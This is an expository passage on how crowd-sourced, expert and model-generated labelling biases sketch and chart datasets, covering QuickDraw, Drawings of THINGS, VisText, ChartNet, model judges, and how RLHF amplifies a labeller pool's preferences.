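Those are the errors of a second model, but the paper also contains indirect evidence about the game itself. That model's overall error rate is an average of its false-negative and false-positive rates, weighted by how many drawings the game recognised and how many it didn't. The published rates therefore imply that the game recognised roughly 80% of the British test drawings and 90% of the Canadian ones. Part of that gap is probably because the network had seen more North American outlets. But the rejected drawings from both countries had no clear shape on average, so some of the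 British failures may have been poor drawings, and a three-pin socket may be harder to draw in a few seconds.

Sattigeri and colleagues also tried to reduce this bias by training a model to generate a replacement dataset in which country and recognition were less closely linked. They then trained a new classifier on it. The gap in false negative rates shrank from 5.3 percentage points to 2.4. However, the new classifier also accepted more of the drawings that the game had rejected. The share rose from 26% to 42% for Britain and from 37% to 49% for Canada. The generated British and Canadian outlets had also become more like each other. That helps if the goal is to treat two groups of players equally, but it makes the data less suitable for teaching a model what a British outlet looks like.

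### The shoe example

Jana and Lovejoy give the clearest example of a dominant drawing style limiting what a classifier accepts. They looked at more than 115,000 QuickDraw drawings of shoes and found that a sneaker-like style was overwhelmingly common. As a result, they write, the network "learned to recognize only this style" as a shoe. A player who drew a high heel well would still have lost the round.

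The explanation is plausible, but the post gives no supporting figures, such as the share of shoes that were sneakers or how often the network recognised boots or heels, and doesn't say how anyone tested it. "Only" may well be too strong. British outlets were a minority style too, and the game still seems to have recognised most of them, which suggests that a rare style is usually less likely to be recognised but still can be. The post also doesn't say whether the 115,000 drawings include failures. If they don't, sneakers could dominate partly because the network failed to recognise other shoes.

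Country labels would help more with drawings of power outlets than with drawings of shoes. A developer who knows that British drawings are scarce can give them extra weight in training. But people in every country wear several kinds of shoe, and if most players everywhere draw a sneaker, adding drawings from more countries won't bring in many heels. The developer would have to sort the drawings by style or ask people to draw particular kinds of shoe.

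### Where 2.6 billion drawings came from

Pera and colleagues had drawings from 236 countries and territories, made between November 2016 and December 2019. The United States supplied 41.3% of them, followed by Great Britain with 6.3% and Brazil with 4.4%. The United States, Great Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together supplied more than half. India supplied 2.3%. Finland supplied more than Indonesia, which has about fifty times as many people.

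Kenya's 0.03% of the collection is still nearly 800,000 drawings, or more than 2,000 for each word. That is plenty for a study of how Kenyans draw, but training a model on the whole collection would mean using well over a thousand American drawings for each Kenyan one.

To study national differences, Pera and colleagues used drawings from the 100 countries that contributed the most, taking at most 10,000 drawings of each concept from each country, which left 223 million. They used an image model to turn each drawing into a list of numbers describing its appearance, then ran an algorithm to find dense groups of similar drawings. The median concept had two groups, while donuts had one, watermelons nine and crows 21. Some groups reflect different ideas of a concept, such as a slice of pizza and a whole pizza. Others have little to do with how people think of the concept, such as fish facing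 left and fish facing right. Some concepts barely formed groups, and the algorithm left 98.9% of the dragon drawings ungrouped.

The method could easily miss a form that people draw in only one country, because the researchers treated any group with less than 1% of the drawings as noise. The average concept had about 650,000 drawings after the cap, so a group needed about 6,500 to count. One country could contribute at most 10,000, so about two thirds of its players would have had to draw the local form. A country with Kenya's numbers couldn't have reached the threshold even if every player had drawn that form. The median of two is therefore better evidence about widely shared forms than about local ones.

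For each country $c$ and group $k$, the researchers then calculated an odds ratio:

$$OR_{c,k} = \frac{N_{c,k}/N_{c,\neg k}}{N_{\neg c,k}/N_{\neg c,\neg k}}$$

$N_{c,k}$ is the number of the country's drawings in the group, and $\neg$ means "not". If 30% of one country's phone drawings showed landlines and 20% of everyone else's did, the odds ratio would be about 1.7. Two countries count as similar if their odds ratios follow the same pattern across many concepts.

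When Pera and colleagues linked the most similar countries, the countries formed recognisable regions: the English-speaking countries, South America, Europe, the post-Soviet states, Africa and the Middle East, and Asia. Jana and Lovejoy had already noticed regional habits in 2017 by overlaying drawings. Cats looked much alike everywhere, but chairs faced forwards in some places and sideways in others, and mug handles pointed in different directions.

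Pera and colleagues also compared their sketch-based network of countries with one based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They built a third network by translating the prompts into each country's main language and measuring how close the translations were in a language model. Across many versions of the comparison, the sketch network matched the survey network 32% better than the translation network did.

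The 32% figure depends heavily on which countries are included. It comes from the 100-country version, in which 51 countries had usable survey scores. With only the 50 or 25 largest contributors, the advantage was between 3% and 4%. The word measure is also a weak comparison, because it treats countries with the same main language as identical and so can't distinguish Australia from the United States. In the 100-country version, the sketches correlated only weakly with the survey (0.23) after allowing for the words. The regional pattern is good evidence that QuickDraw contains real national habits, but the 32% is a poor measure of how large they are.

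The collection has no information on players' age, education or economic background, or on whether they drew with a mouse or a finger, so no one can tell how much of a national difference is due to who plays the game in each country. If most players in one country were teenagers on phones and most in another were office workers on laptops, their drawings would differ for reasons that have little to do with nationality. Pera and colleagues think players are probably better off than average, since they need a device, an internet connection and spare time.

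### How much people within a country differ

In *Characterizing Variability in Shared Meaning through Millions of Sketches*, Lewis, Balamurugan and colleagues (2021) used the public QuickDraw data to study where, and for which words, people draw most alike. They needed a way to measure how similar two drawings are, so they asked people to rate 1,000 pairs of drawings of trees, bread, chairs, houses and birds on a seven-point scale. They kept the answers of 267 raters who passed an attention check, which tested whether they noticed that two identical drawings were identical.

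They then looked for a formula to predict the ratings. They started with the Hausdorff distance, which treats drawings $A$ and $B$ as sets of points and finds the point that is farthest from anything in the other drawing:

$$H(A,B) = \max\left(\max_{a \in A}\min_{b \in B}\lVert a-b\rVert,\ \max_{b \in B}\min_{a \in A}\lVert a-b\rVert\right)$$

The measure's logarithm accounted for 16% of the variation in people's ratings. A combination of five measures, including differences in the number and length of strokes, accounted for 28% on the same pairs that the researchers had used to fit it, leaving almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Two identical birds facing opposite ways, for example, have many mismatched points, though a person would immediately see that they are alike.

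Lewis and colleagues applied the formula to 5.76 million drawings, 1,000 per word per country, covering 288 words and the 20 countries with the most drawings. They measured variability as the standard deviation of the distances between drawings divided by the mean distance. Drawings varied more in countries with smaller and less dense populations, which fits the researchers' idea that people who interact more come to share conventions. But there were only 20 countries, and their variability differed little, from about 0.135 to 0.15. The word being drawn made more difference than the country. Drawings varied less for emotionally intense things, such as tornadoes, and for pleasant things, such as angels. They also varied less for concrete things, but mainly because the list included shapes such as circles and squares.

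In the same study, people drew more alike if their countries were close together, had similar languages or had exchanged many migrants. All three effects were tiny. The largest coefficient was 0.008, while the predicted dissimilarity ratings averaged 4.78 out of 7.

A weak measure often hides real differences, so the true effects could be larger, but it could also create false differences. Two of the five measures depend on strokes, and people probably make different strokes with a finger than with a mouse. If neighbouring countries use similar devices, they could look culturally similar for that reason alone. Still, Pera and colleagues found the same broad pattern with a different measure, so the pattern is unlikely to come entirely from the formula.

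### Drawings from people the researchers know something about

In their 2020 survey, Xu and colleagues argued that sketch datasets should record details such as drawers' gender, nationality and skill, and knew of none that did. Drawings of THINGS (2026) records much of this. Its drawers worked under very different conditions from QuickDraw's players.

| | QuickDraw | Drawings of THINGS |
|---|---|---|
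| Reason to take part | A free game | Pay of $15 an hour |
| Prompt | One of about 345 | One of 1,854, with a clarification for 204 of them, such as "bat (animal)" |
| Time | 20 seconds, or until the network guesses | No limit |
| Device | Anything, unrecorded | Desktop or laptop only |
| Test for keeping a drawing | The network recognised it (full collection) | Most reviewers judged it valid |

The 1,314 drawers each made 24 drawings. The median session took 21 minutes, or a little over 50 seconds per drawing, including time spent on the questions. Mukherjee and colleagues asked them to draw so that someone who didn't know the word could guess it.

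Six people working with the researchers then checked the 29,876 drawings submitted. At least three of them saw each drawing with its prompt and marked the drawing invalid if it was an illegible scribble, written text or something offensive. The researchers removed the 1,249 drawings (4.18%) that didn't get a majority of "valid" votes. They acknowledge that these rules are somewhat subjective, since people may disagree about whether a drawing is legible.

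Still, this filter has much less effect on style than QuickDraw's. A reviewer who sees the word "shoe" and a drawing of a high heel has no reason to reject it. The dataset also keeps drawings that hardly anyone could identify. When other people chose from the 1,854 names, their guesses included the right one only 26.5% of the time on average, and nobody identified "mongoose", "mint" or "moccasin". Keeping only recognised drawings would have removed those objects and the evidence that people find them hard to draw.

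Knowing what an object looks like seems to matter more than drawing skill for producing a recognisable sketch. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of self-rated skill was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in how often people recognised someone's drawings, but skill ratings explained only 3% of the variation between drawers. After each drawing, the drawers also said whether they knew what the object looked like in real life. For the 1,300 objects with both answers, people recognised 22.1% of the drawings by those who said they knew and 11.5% of the drawings by those who said they didn't. A developer who wants more recognisable drawings might therefore do better to check that people know the object than to hire those who call themselves good at drawing.

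Recording age and education also lets developers adjust for an unbalanced pool. If a group makes up a share $p_g$ of the drawers and $P_g$ of the target population, each of its drawings can count with weight

$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{p_g}$$

If people over 60 were 10% of the drawers but 25% of the users, each would count two and a half times. A developer using QuickDraw can weight drawings this way by country but not by age. Even with good records, the method is limited by the number of drawings. Drawings of THINGS, for example, has only about 15 per object. That is enough to test whether older people's drawings are harder to recognise in general, but not whether older people draw phones differently, because that comparison might rest on three or four drawings.

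Weighting also can't help a group with no drawers, since $p_g$ is then zero. All the drawers came from Prolific, and the questionnaire asked for their state of residence, not their country. The rules excluded phones and tablets, so the dataset has no drawings by people who own only a phone, and very few, if any, that look drawn with a fingertip. A tool for sketching on tablets would therefore have to process lines unlike those in its training data. People who sign up for paid online studies may also differ from everyone else in ways that questions about age and education wouldn't reveal.

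The people who guessed what the drawings showed were also recruited through Prolific, so their scores measure how well one group of Prolific workers recognises another group's drawings. A three-pin power outlet might score poorly for the same reason it did in QuickDraw. Unlike QuickDraw, Mukherjee and colleagues' dataset keeps the drawings with low scores, so someone could test whether people in Britain recognise them.

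## What crowd-sourcing speeds up and which biases it brings

Many of the captions, ratings and drawings described so far came from crowd platforms, where researchers can buy a lot of work quickly and cheaply. For VisText, Tang and colleagues paid $3.25 for a session of about 14 minutes, in which one person captioned five charts. At that rate, the dataset's 12,441 captions took about 2,490 sessions, or 580 hours of work, and cost about $8,100, or 65 cents each. The actual cost was higher, because this estimate leaves out the platform's fees, the pilot runs and the captions that the researchers threw away.

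One person working 40 hours a week would need more than 14 weeks to write all those captions. A hundred people working at once could do it in about six hours, because each caption depends only on the chart and the instructions. Real projects take longer, since people come and go as they like. Crowd-sourcing doesn't speed up other parts of the job. Tang and colleagues still had to pilot the task, remove hard-to-read charts by hand and check the captions for offensive or personal content.

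Working separately also means that no writer sees the whole dataset. A single writer who always began with the highest value would probably notice by the five-hundredth caption, but two thousand people who write five captions each won't notice if they all share this habit.

### Who signs up, and who passes the filters

The TU-Berlin and Sketchy drawings came from Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed on 30 September 2026. More than 500,000 people had signed up for it. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes joining in 2015 after an illness made working from home necessary, and writes that the marketing for such work targeted single parents, caregivers and disabled people. The worker pool may therefore have included more people who were at home all day than a random sample would.

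The University of Waterloo's *Use of crowdsourcing services and other online panels* cites a 2010 estimate that over 80% of Mechanical Turk workers lived in the United States or India, and a 2020 estimate that 57% were women. The location estimate is too old to describe the site's last years, but it is close in time to TU-Berlin, which appeared in 2012, so many of that dataset's 20,000 sketches may well come from those two countries.

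The surviving platforms publish more about how many people they can supply than about who those people are. Prolific's *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down* advertises more than 200,000 active participants and over 300 filters for selecting them. According to CloudResearch's *Connect FAQs*, Connect admits only adults in the United States, who find it through advertisements, friends, message boards and YouTube videos. Recruiting through friends and message boards tends to bring in people who resemble existing participants. The platforms' pools also overlap to some extent, so a researcher who switches platforms to get a different crowd may meet some of the same people again. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, an organiser of Mechanical Turk workers said that many had moved to competitors.

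Filters narrow the pool further. Besides its rules on eyesight, VisText required people to be comfortable reading and writing English and "comfortable with interpreting charts and graphics". The chart requirement probably reduced label errors, but it also kept out people who find charts difficult. They are among those with most to gain from captions, and they might have mentioned things that confident readers take for granted. Because people assessed themselves, the requirement may also have let in some who overrated their ability or just wanted the work.

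The same tools can widen a pool. Prolific's *Product Updates* describes quotas for age and country, and samples that follow the regional distribution of the American or British population. A quota can ensure that a fifth of the caption writers are over 65, but they will still be people who do paid tasks online. Quotas also slow collection, because the last few places may stay open for days after the easier ones have filled.

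### When a few people do much of the work

Platforms usually pay by the task, so a fast worker has a reason to keep going. If nobody sets a limit, a small group can produce much of a dataset, and the number of people who took part then exaggerates its variety. A better measure is the effective number of labellers. If $s_i$ is the share of the dataset that labeller $i$ produced, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

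The effective number of labellers in a dataset is the number of equally busy labellers whose personal habits would average out as much as those of the actual labellers do. If a hundred people each write 1% of the captions, the effective number is 100. If ten of them write half the captions and the other ninety write the rest, with the work split equally within each group, it falls to 36.

Sketchy's 644 workers made 117 drawings each on average, whereas each person in Drawings of THINGS made 24. Limiting each person's share in this way spreads the work, but requires recruiting more people and paying each of them to read the instructions. The limit matters most when labellers write or draw freely. Although a heavy contributor does little harm to L2 statistics if they read bar heights correctly, one who ignores outliers can leave them out of a large part of a caption dataset.

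### Examples that labellers copy

Instructions can make a large crowd's work as uniform as a small crowd's, even if everyone does the same amount. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 crowd-sourced text datasets, most of them collections of questions. For each dataset, they searched the workers' writing for the most common wording in the instructions' examples. On average, that wording appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the collected data.

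In one dataset, Quoref, four of the eleven examples asked for the name of a person or thing, and so did well over half of the workers' questions. Parmar and colleagues compared data collected with and without examples for two of the datasets. The favoured wording was much less common without examples, which is good evidence that workers were copying them rather than just writing questions typical of the task.

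The copying also affected models. When Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions with the favoured wording, scores on other questions were on average 24.5% lower for the smaller models and 8.3% lower for the larger ones. Even the larger ones had under a billion parameters, so the change of wording might hardly affect a current model. With captions, however, the model learns to produce the labellers' wording, so a bigger model will reproduce their habits at least as well as a small one.

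VisText gave every writer the same worked example, a scatterplot of cars with two good answers. One starts with the countries whose cars have the most and fewest miles per gallon, and the other with the overall trend, that mileage falls as horsepower rises. Many of the sample captions Tang and colleagues print from their trained models follow a similar pattern, giving the most and least popular category in a bar chart or stating that a line "has increased" between two years. Sighted people might write like that without seeing the examples, so this is weak evidence of copying. Giving half the writers different examples would have shown whether the examples influenced their captions.

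Parmar and colleagues recommend a similar method, in which each labeller sees a different random sample from a growing collection of earlier answers. Adding more examples may not work. In five of the 14 datasets, the favoured wording was even more common in workers' answers than in the instructions, although those instructions contained relatively many examples.

### Tired and strained labellers

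Tired annotators can make random mistakes, but they can also bias the data if many of them take the same shortcut, such as writing only one sentence about a chart's tallest bar.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a simple formula for this kind of effect in preference pairs. Let $p_0$ be the probability that labellers in their ordinary state prefer one output to another, $f$ the share of judgments that people make under strain, and $\delta$ the change in preference that strain causes. The probability recorded in the data is then

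$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the preference for one output by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47.

Those values are illustrations. The paper sets out a hypothesis, an auditing method and a plan for a pilot, but it contains no measurements of labellers. The pilot would test whether certain features of models' answers can be measured reliably, not whether a labeller's state caused them. The hypothesis also concerns psychological strain, especially from distressing material, more than ordinary tiredness. Few charts are distressing, although someone might moderate violent content in the morning and compare charts in the afternoon. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat such carry-over as possible but unproven.

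Their suggestion to look for changes within a session would work for charts. Someone with VisText's original records could check whether writers' fifth captions are shorter than their first or contain fewer L3 statements. Tang and colleagues assigned the charts at random, so a consistent difference would probably come from tiredness or practice rather than from the charts. Harrison and colleagues' repeat ratings are mildly reassuring, since people mostly gave the same infographics similar scores the second time. But scores that differ by a point or less could still include a small shift by everyone in the same direction.

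### AI-written answers from crowd workers

A worker who earns 65 cents for a caption can save several minutes by asking a chatbot to write it. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in total and found that the share of AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They also varied the length of the survey, asked people not to use AI, and blocked copy and paste. Such measures reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data, since someone who can't paste may type a careless answer instead.

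Other evidence suggests that AI-written answers are widespread, though not universal. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven survey studies and found a significantly higher percentage of AI-generated answers in those from after 2022. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds reported seeing AI-written answers. That figure includes only what researchers noticed, so it could miss a lot of well-disguised use.

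The gap between platforms matters for chart data because VisText used Prolific. The high figure comes from a site that has closed, but some of its workers have moved elsewhere and may have kept the habit. VisText appeared in 2023, so most of its captions probably predate the habit. A team repeating the project today couldn't assume that $8,100 would buy 12,441 descriptions written by people.

An AI-written caption may be accurate, fluent and better than what the worker would have written. The trouble appears when many workers send the same chart and instructions to similar models, because a model tends to favour the most likely answer. Take the bus chart described earlier, where most people would mention the crash and Ben described the slow climb. Suppose that 25% of people would write about the climb, but a model would do so only 5% of the time. If a share $a$ of workers use the model, the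 share of captions about the climb is

$$0.25(1-a) + 0.05a$$

The share of captions that describe the climb falls from 23% when 10% of workers use the model to 9% when 80% do. Checking the captions one at a time wouldn't reveal this problem, because a caption about the crash is good on its own.

The effective number of labellers falls even faster. If ten workers out of a hundred submit text from the same model, and the model counts as one contributor, the effective number drops from 100 to about 53. If eighty do so, it drops below two. These figures are the worst case, since people use different models and edit the output. But even modest AI use could remove much of the variety that a large crowd should provide.

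Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 63.6% named an AI-like writing style as a sign, making it the most common, and 31.8% named high similarity across workers. The similarity finding fits the argument, but it is partly circular, because some of the researchers used similarity to identify answers as AI-written. More than half of the 44 excluded suspicious answers, and 38.6% rejected workers' submissions. Removing answers because of their style could introduce another bias, against people who naturally write smooth, formal prose.

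Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which depends less on style. A person composing a caption usually pauses and deletes words, while pasted text appears all at once. A worker can defeat this check by retyping the chatbot's answer, but that saves less time than pasting it.

### Experts and generated charts

Developers can replace crowd workers with trained labellers or with models that generate or judge the data. Each option removes some errors and moves the subjective choices from the crowd workers to their replacements.

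| Method | Speed | What is easy to check | Who or what decides what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd writers, as in VisText | About 21 captions per paid hour | Values and simple trends, against the chart | Many people following the same instructions |
| Graduate-level labellers, as in ChartNet | Depends on the supply of trained people | Values and more complex comparisons | People with similar training, and the project's rules for choosing charts |
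| Code and models, as in ChartNet | Over a million data points a week on more than a hundred processors | Values, against the plotting code | A few models, and the people who wrote their prompts |
| Model judges | Suited to very large numbers of comparisons | Agreement with a reference judge | The reference judge and the scoring rules |

ChartNet's core labellers mostly had graduate-level training in finance, economics or another quantitative subject. A second group at the same level reviewed their work and corrected ambiguous cases. These reviewers should catch misread axes and wrong comparisons much better than an ordinary crowd would. They are less likely to notice bias from a shared idea of what a good description contains, because they have the same background as the labellers.

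VisText's captions average two sentences, while one ChartNet description of a chart on cybersecurity spending takes several paragraphs to follow ten industries through the decade to 2030. An analyst might welcome that detail, but the blind reader in Lundgard and Satyanarayan's study who wanted a layperson's view, not a statistician's, probably wouldn't. Kondic and colleagues also determined which charts the labellers would see, by selecting real-world charts that require more than simple pattern recognition and discarding decorative infographics.

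The 1.5 million synthetic charts were derived from 150,000 existing chart images. One model wrote code to redraw each image, and a second model repeatedly rewrote that code to produce new charts with different data and styles. About 77% of the programs ran. The first model then checked the charts for visual defects, removed those it flagged, and wrote data tables and descriptions for the rest. At the reported speed, the system could produce as many items in about two hours as there are captions in VisText.

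The code gives the exact chart type and values, which makes L1 and L2 content much easier to get right, but it doesn't determine which pattern an L3 description should mention. One model selects that pattern across the whole synthetic collection, so any bias in its selections affects far more charts than a single crowd worker's bias could. The prompts also encourage questions about comparisons, trends and anomalies, and discourage yes/no questions and simple look-ups. In one published example, the question is how the combined value of "baby" and "medium" compares with "war". The answer's arithmetic is correct, but a person seems unlikely to ask that question.

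The defect filter also affects which charts remain in the dataset. Kondic and colleagues had people inspect 3,157 randomly chosen charts, and found readability problems in 14.9% of charts before filtering and 5.9% after it. The filter flagged 36.5% of charts. Of every 1,000 charts, about 149 would have readability problems. The filter would remove about 112 of these and leave about 37, but it would also remove more than 250 charts that people found readable. Some of those may have had harmless flaws that the model correctly detected. But certain chart types triggered the filter more often, and complex ones failed to run more often, so they became rarer in the dataset even though the system had requested all 24 types equally. The QuickDraw recogniser can similarly make unusual drawings rarer.

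Training on ChartNet improves models. A two-billion-parameter model's summarization score rose from 64.0 to 83.9 on ChartNet's own test, where GPT-4o compared each summary with one from the pipeline that produced the training data. Part of this gain may come from learning the pipeline's style. Results on a separate benchmark give some support to both explanations, better summarization and learned style. The same model's BLEU score there rose from 1.6 to 12.4, a large improvement on outside data. A seven-billion-parameter model gained 29.1 points on ChartNet's test, but its BLEU score on the separate benchmark rose only from 6.4 to 7.1.

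### Models as judges

Model judges can compare thousands of captions without the fatigue that affects human raters, but someone still has to decide what counts as a correct judgment. *Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 small open models as judges of answers to chart questions and captions for VisText charts. The models scored single responses or chose between two, using criteria such as factual correctness, informativeness and relevance. The standard of correctness was a set of about 100,000 judgments from two larger models, GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B.

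The best small judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, agreed with GPT-4o on 69.0% of comparisons between L2 and L3 captions and with LLaVA-Critic-70B on 85.1%, so its accuracy depended heavily on which model served as the standard. For L1 captions, it agreed more often with GPT-4o (82.8%) than with LLaVA-Critic-70B (75.3%). In some tests, the judge also received VisText's own caption as a reference, which reintroduced the crowd writer's choice of trend into the judgment.

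The same small judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, had the strongest length bias of the models tested. When it disagreed with the reference, it tended to choose the longer answer. On Laskar and colleagues' measure of this bias, where lower is better, it scored 76.4, against 21.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B. They also tested for position bias by swapping the order of the two answers. LLaVA-Critic-7B did fairly well on this test, scoring 39.6, while another model scored 77.0. Randomising the order can stop position bias from consistently favouring one system. Length bias is harder to correct, because some longer captions are more informative and readers disagree about how much information they want.

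If developers use such a judge to create preference pairs, its biases can enter the training data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise this possibility for emotional style, and the same reasoning applies to a bias toward long captions. The new model could learn to favour long captions even if no person had expressed that preference.

In Laskar and colleagues' human check, two of the paper's authors rated 100 responses on a five-point scale. Their ratings differed from LLaVA-Critic-70B's by an average of 0.81 points and from GPT-4o's by 0.93. Laskar and colleagues treat this as strong agreement, but an average difference is hard to interpret without knowing how varied the ratings were. If the human ratings were evenly divided among 3, 4 and 5, a judge that always answered 4 would be only 0.67 points off on average. Newer models should misread fewer charts than these judges did. But two experts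 in language and vision research can't represent everyone who needs a caption, and only ratings from blind readers could show whether a judge shares their preferences.

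## How a small labeller pool's preferences reach a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning reproduces a pool's habits, whether the pool is a crowd, a team of graduates or another model. Training pairs push a model towards the pool's mix of answers. Preference pairs can amplify a modest majority among labellers into a near-certain preference in the model.

### What a model learns from training pairs

Take one chart $x$, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a caption from the pool would be $y$. If the dataset held many captions for that chart, the average of the training loss given earlier would be

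$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = H(q) + D(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

$H(q)$ measures how varied the pool's captions are, and training can't change it. $D(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the pool's, and it is zero only when the two match. The loss is therefore lowest when the model writes each caption exactly as often as the pool would. If labeller $k$ writes a share $s_k$ of the captions, with probabilities $q_k$, then $q = \sum_k s_k q_k$, so someone who wrote a quarter of the dataset has a quarter of the influence.

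In practice, fine-tuning only partly reproduces the labellers' preferences. Most charts have a single caption, so the model has to generalise from similar charts, and it still has tendencies from its first round of training.

The way a tool chooses its output also affects which preferences reach users. Suppose again that a quarter of the pool would write about the slow climb in the bus chart and the rest about the crash. A tool that samples from a perfectly trained model would describe the climb a quarter of the time. Many tools instead return the most probable output to avoid odd results, so every user would read about the crash.

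A pool's preferences affect sketch data differently, because its members produce the drawings themselves. Suppose 2% of a pool's "phone" drawings show only a landline handset, and 5% of its "dumbbell" drawings look much the same. If both words come up equally often, a perfectly trained model will give such a drawing a 2/(2 + 5), or 29%, probability of being a phone. For people who draw only the handset in 20% of their "phone" drawings, the correct probability would be 20/(20 + 5), or 80%. The model's estimate is therefore right for the original pool but too low for the second group, even though every label in the dataset is correct.

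### How preference pairs turn a majority into a rule

If a reward model gives charts X and Y the scores $r_X$ and $r_Y$, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the probability that a labeller prefers X at

$$P(X \succ Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_X - r_Y)}}$$

Suppose group A prefers X to Y 80% of the time and group B prefers X 20% of the time. If 90% of the labellers are from group A and the rest are from group B, the pool will choose X 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The reward model fits that share when $r_X - r_Y = \ln(0.74/0.26)$, or about 1.05. In a population with equal numbers of each group, the share would be 50% and the reward gap would be zero.

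The learned gap matches neither group's gap, which would be 1.39 for A and −1.39 for B. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same averaging to labellers' states of mind instead of groups, and point out that the next stage of training can amplify any shift the reward model has learned.

That next stage tunes the main model towards high scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. If $p_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

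$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model drew X and Y equally often, the tuned model's odds of drawing X are $(0.74/0.26)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ it draws X 74% of the time, matching the pool's preference. With $\beta = 0.5$ the figure is 89%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is above 99.9%. Direct preference optimization aims for the same result. Training usually stops before it gets that far, but a light penalty (small $\beta$) still pushes the model towards drawing X almost every time, even though only about three quarters of labellers prefer it.

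Bakshi and colleagues asked ten volunteers and a set of vision models to choose between the charts in each of 24 pairs, putting each question to the models several times. The four leading models varied less in their answers than the volunteers did on 21 to 24 of the pairs. A predictor that knew how the volunteers' opinions were divided would have varied less on about 11. This only suggests that preference training makes models more uniform, because something else may have caused the difference.

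An average satisfaction score could easily hide the harm. If a tool always draws X, people in group A get the chart they prefer 80% of the time and people in group B 20% of the time. If the groups are the same size, the average is 50%, the same as if the tool chose each chart by coin toss. The skewed pool has moved satisfaction from group B to group A without lowering the average.

### Small pools and unrepresentative pools

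A small pool is a matter of luck, since another ten people from the same place might have had different tastes, whereas pool bias is there at any size. The earlier formula for the error of an average assumed one rating per labeller. Suppose instead that $K$ labellers contribute equally to $N$ ratings. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between labellers' typical ratings and $\sigma_e^2$ the remaining variance from one rating to the next. The expected squared error of the average is then

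$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}$$

where $b$ is again the pool bias. The last two terms are the variance of the mean, and its square root is the standard error. When labellers contribute unequally, the effective number of labellers described earlier takes the place of $K$.

The remaining variance can be large. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe someone who scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the reward-model method above.) But this variance shrinks quickly as ratings accumulate, while the variance from differences between labellers shrinks only when more people join.

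With $\sigma_b^2 = 0.25$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 1$, the errors are as follows. The last column adds a pool bias of 0.3 points.

| Labellers ($K$) | Ratings ($N$) | Standard error | Typical error with a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.158 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.158 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.30 |

Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same 10 people barely reduces the error. Going from 10 people to 200 cuts the random error by about three quarters, but does little to reduce error from a biased pool.

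Bakshi and colleagues' panel of ten is small, but it may still be reasonably representative of their intended users, people who regularly use AI tools in spreadsheets, because all ten often read charts and nine were confident in their ability to perceive them. *HPSv3* (2025), which describes a model that scores images by human preference, has a different problem, because 88.95% of its labellers were aged 18 to 40. The paper presents this as an advantage, citing their familiarity with fashion trends. If the model is meant to reflect the tastes of adults in general, adding more labellers from the same source won't correct the shortage of older people.

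### Models that learn individual labellers' habits

The clearest evidence that a model can pick up one person's habits dates from 2019 and concerns text. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant used BERT, a small language model by today's standards, to study three datasets of sentences and questions written by crowd workers.

"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" (Geva et al., 2019) tested whether language models pick up the habits of the people who write their training examples. Telling a model who had written each example raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and by about one and a half points on CommonsenseQA and MNLI, though one of those smaller gains could have been chance. A model trained to guess the writer from the text alone was good at recognising the writers who had contributed the most examples,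 including one who had produced 24% of OpenBookQA. It did much worse on MNLI, which had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples.

In the most important test, Geva and colleagues excluded some writers' examples from training, then compared the model's accuracy on those writers' questions with its accuracy on a random split of the same size. For OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on the excluded writers' questions in all five trials. The 23-point drop is based on only about 44 questions, so its exact size is unreliable, but a drop in every trial is unlikely to be due to chance. Results for the other two datasets were mixed.

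To test whether the writers missing from the training data had written harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into that data while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in the two smaller datasets, which suggests that the model had been unfamiliar with the writer's style. Accuracy hardly changed in MNLI.

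A current model would probably answer those science questions correctly whoever wrote them, but a caption model would still learn its writers' styles. Those styles seem fairly stable. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines two datasets in which four people labelled pairs of sentences and explained each decision. In one dataset, one person chose "neutral" more often than anyone else, and another chose "contradiction" more often than anyone else. It also compares how the four wrote their explanations.

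Geva and colleagues recommend testing a model on data from labellers who contributed nothing to its training set. This would be easy for chart captions if the dataset recorded an anonymous ID for each writer. Without those IDs, a model could score well on captions by writers in its training data and worse on everyone else's, and its developers wouldn't know.

### Training on one group's ratings

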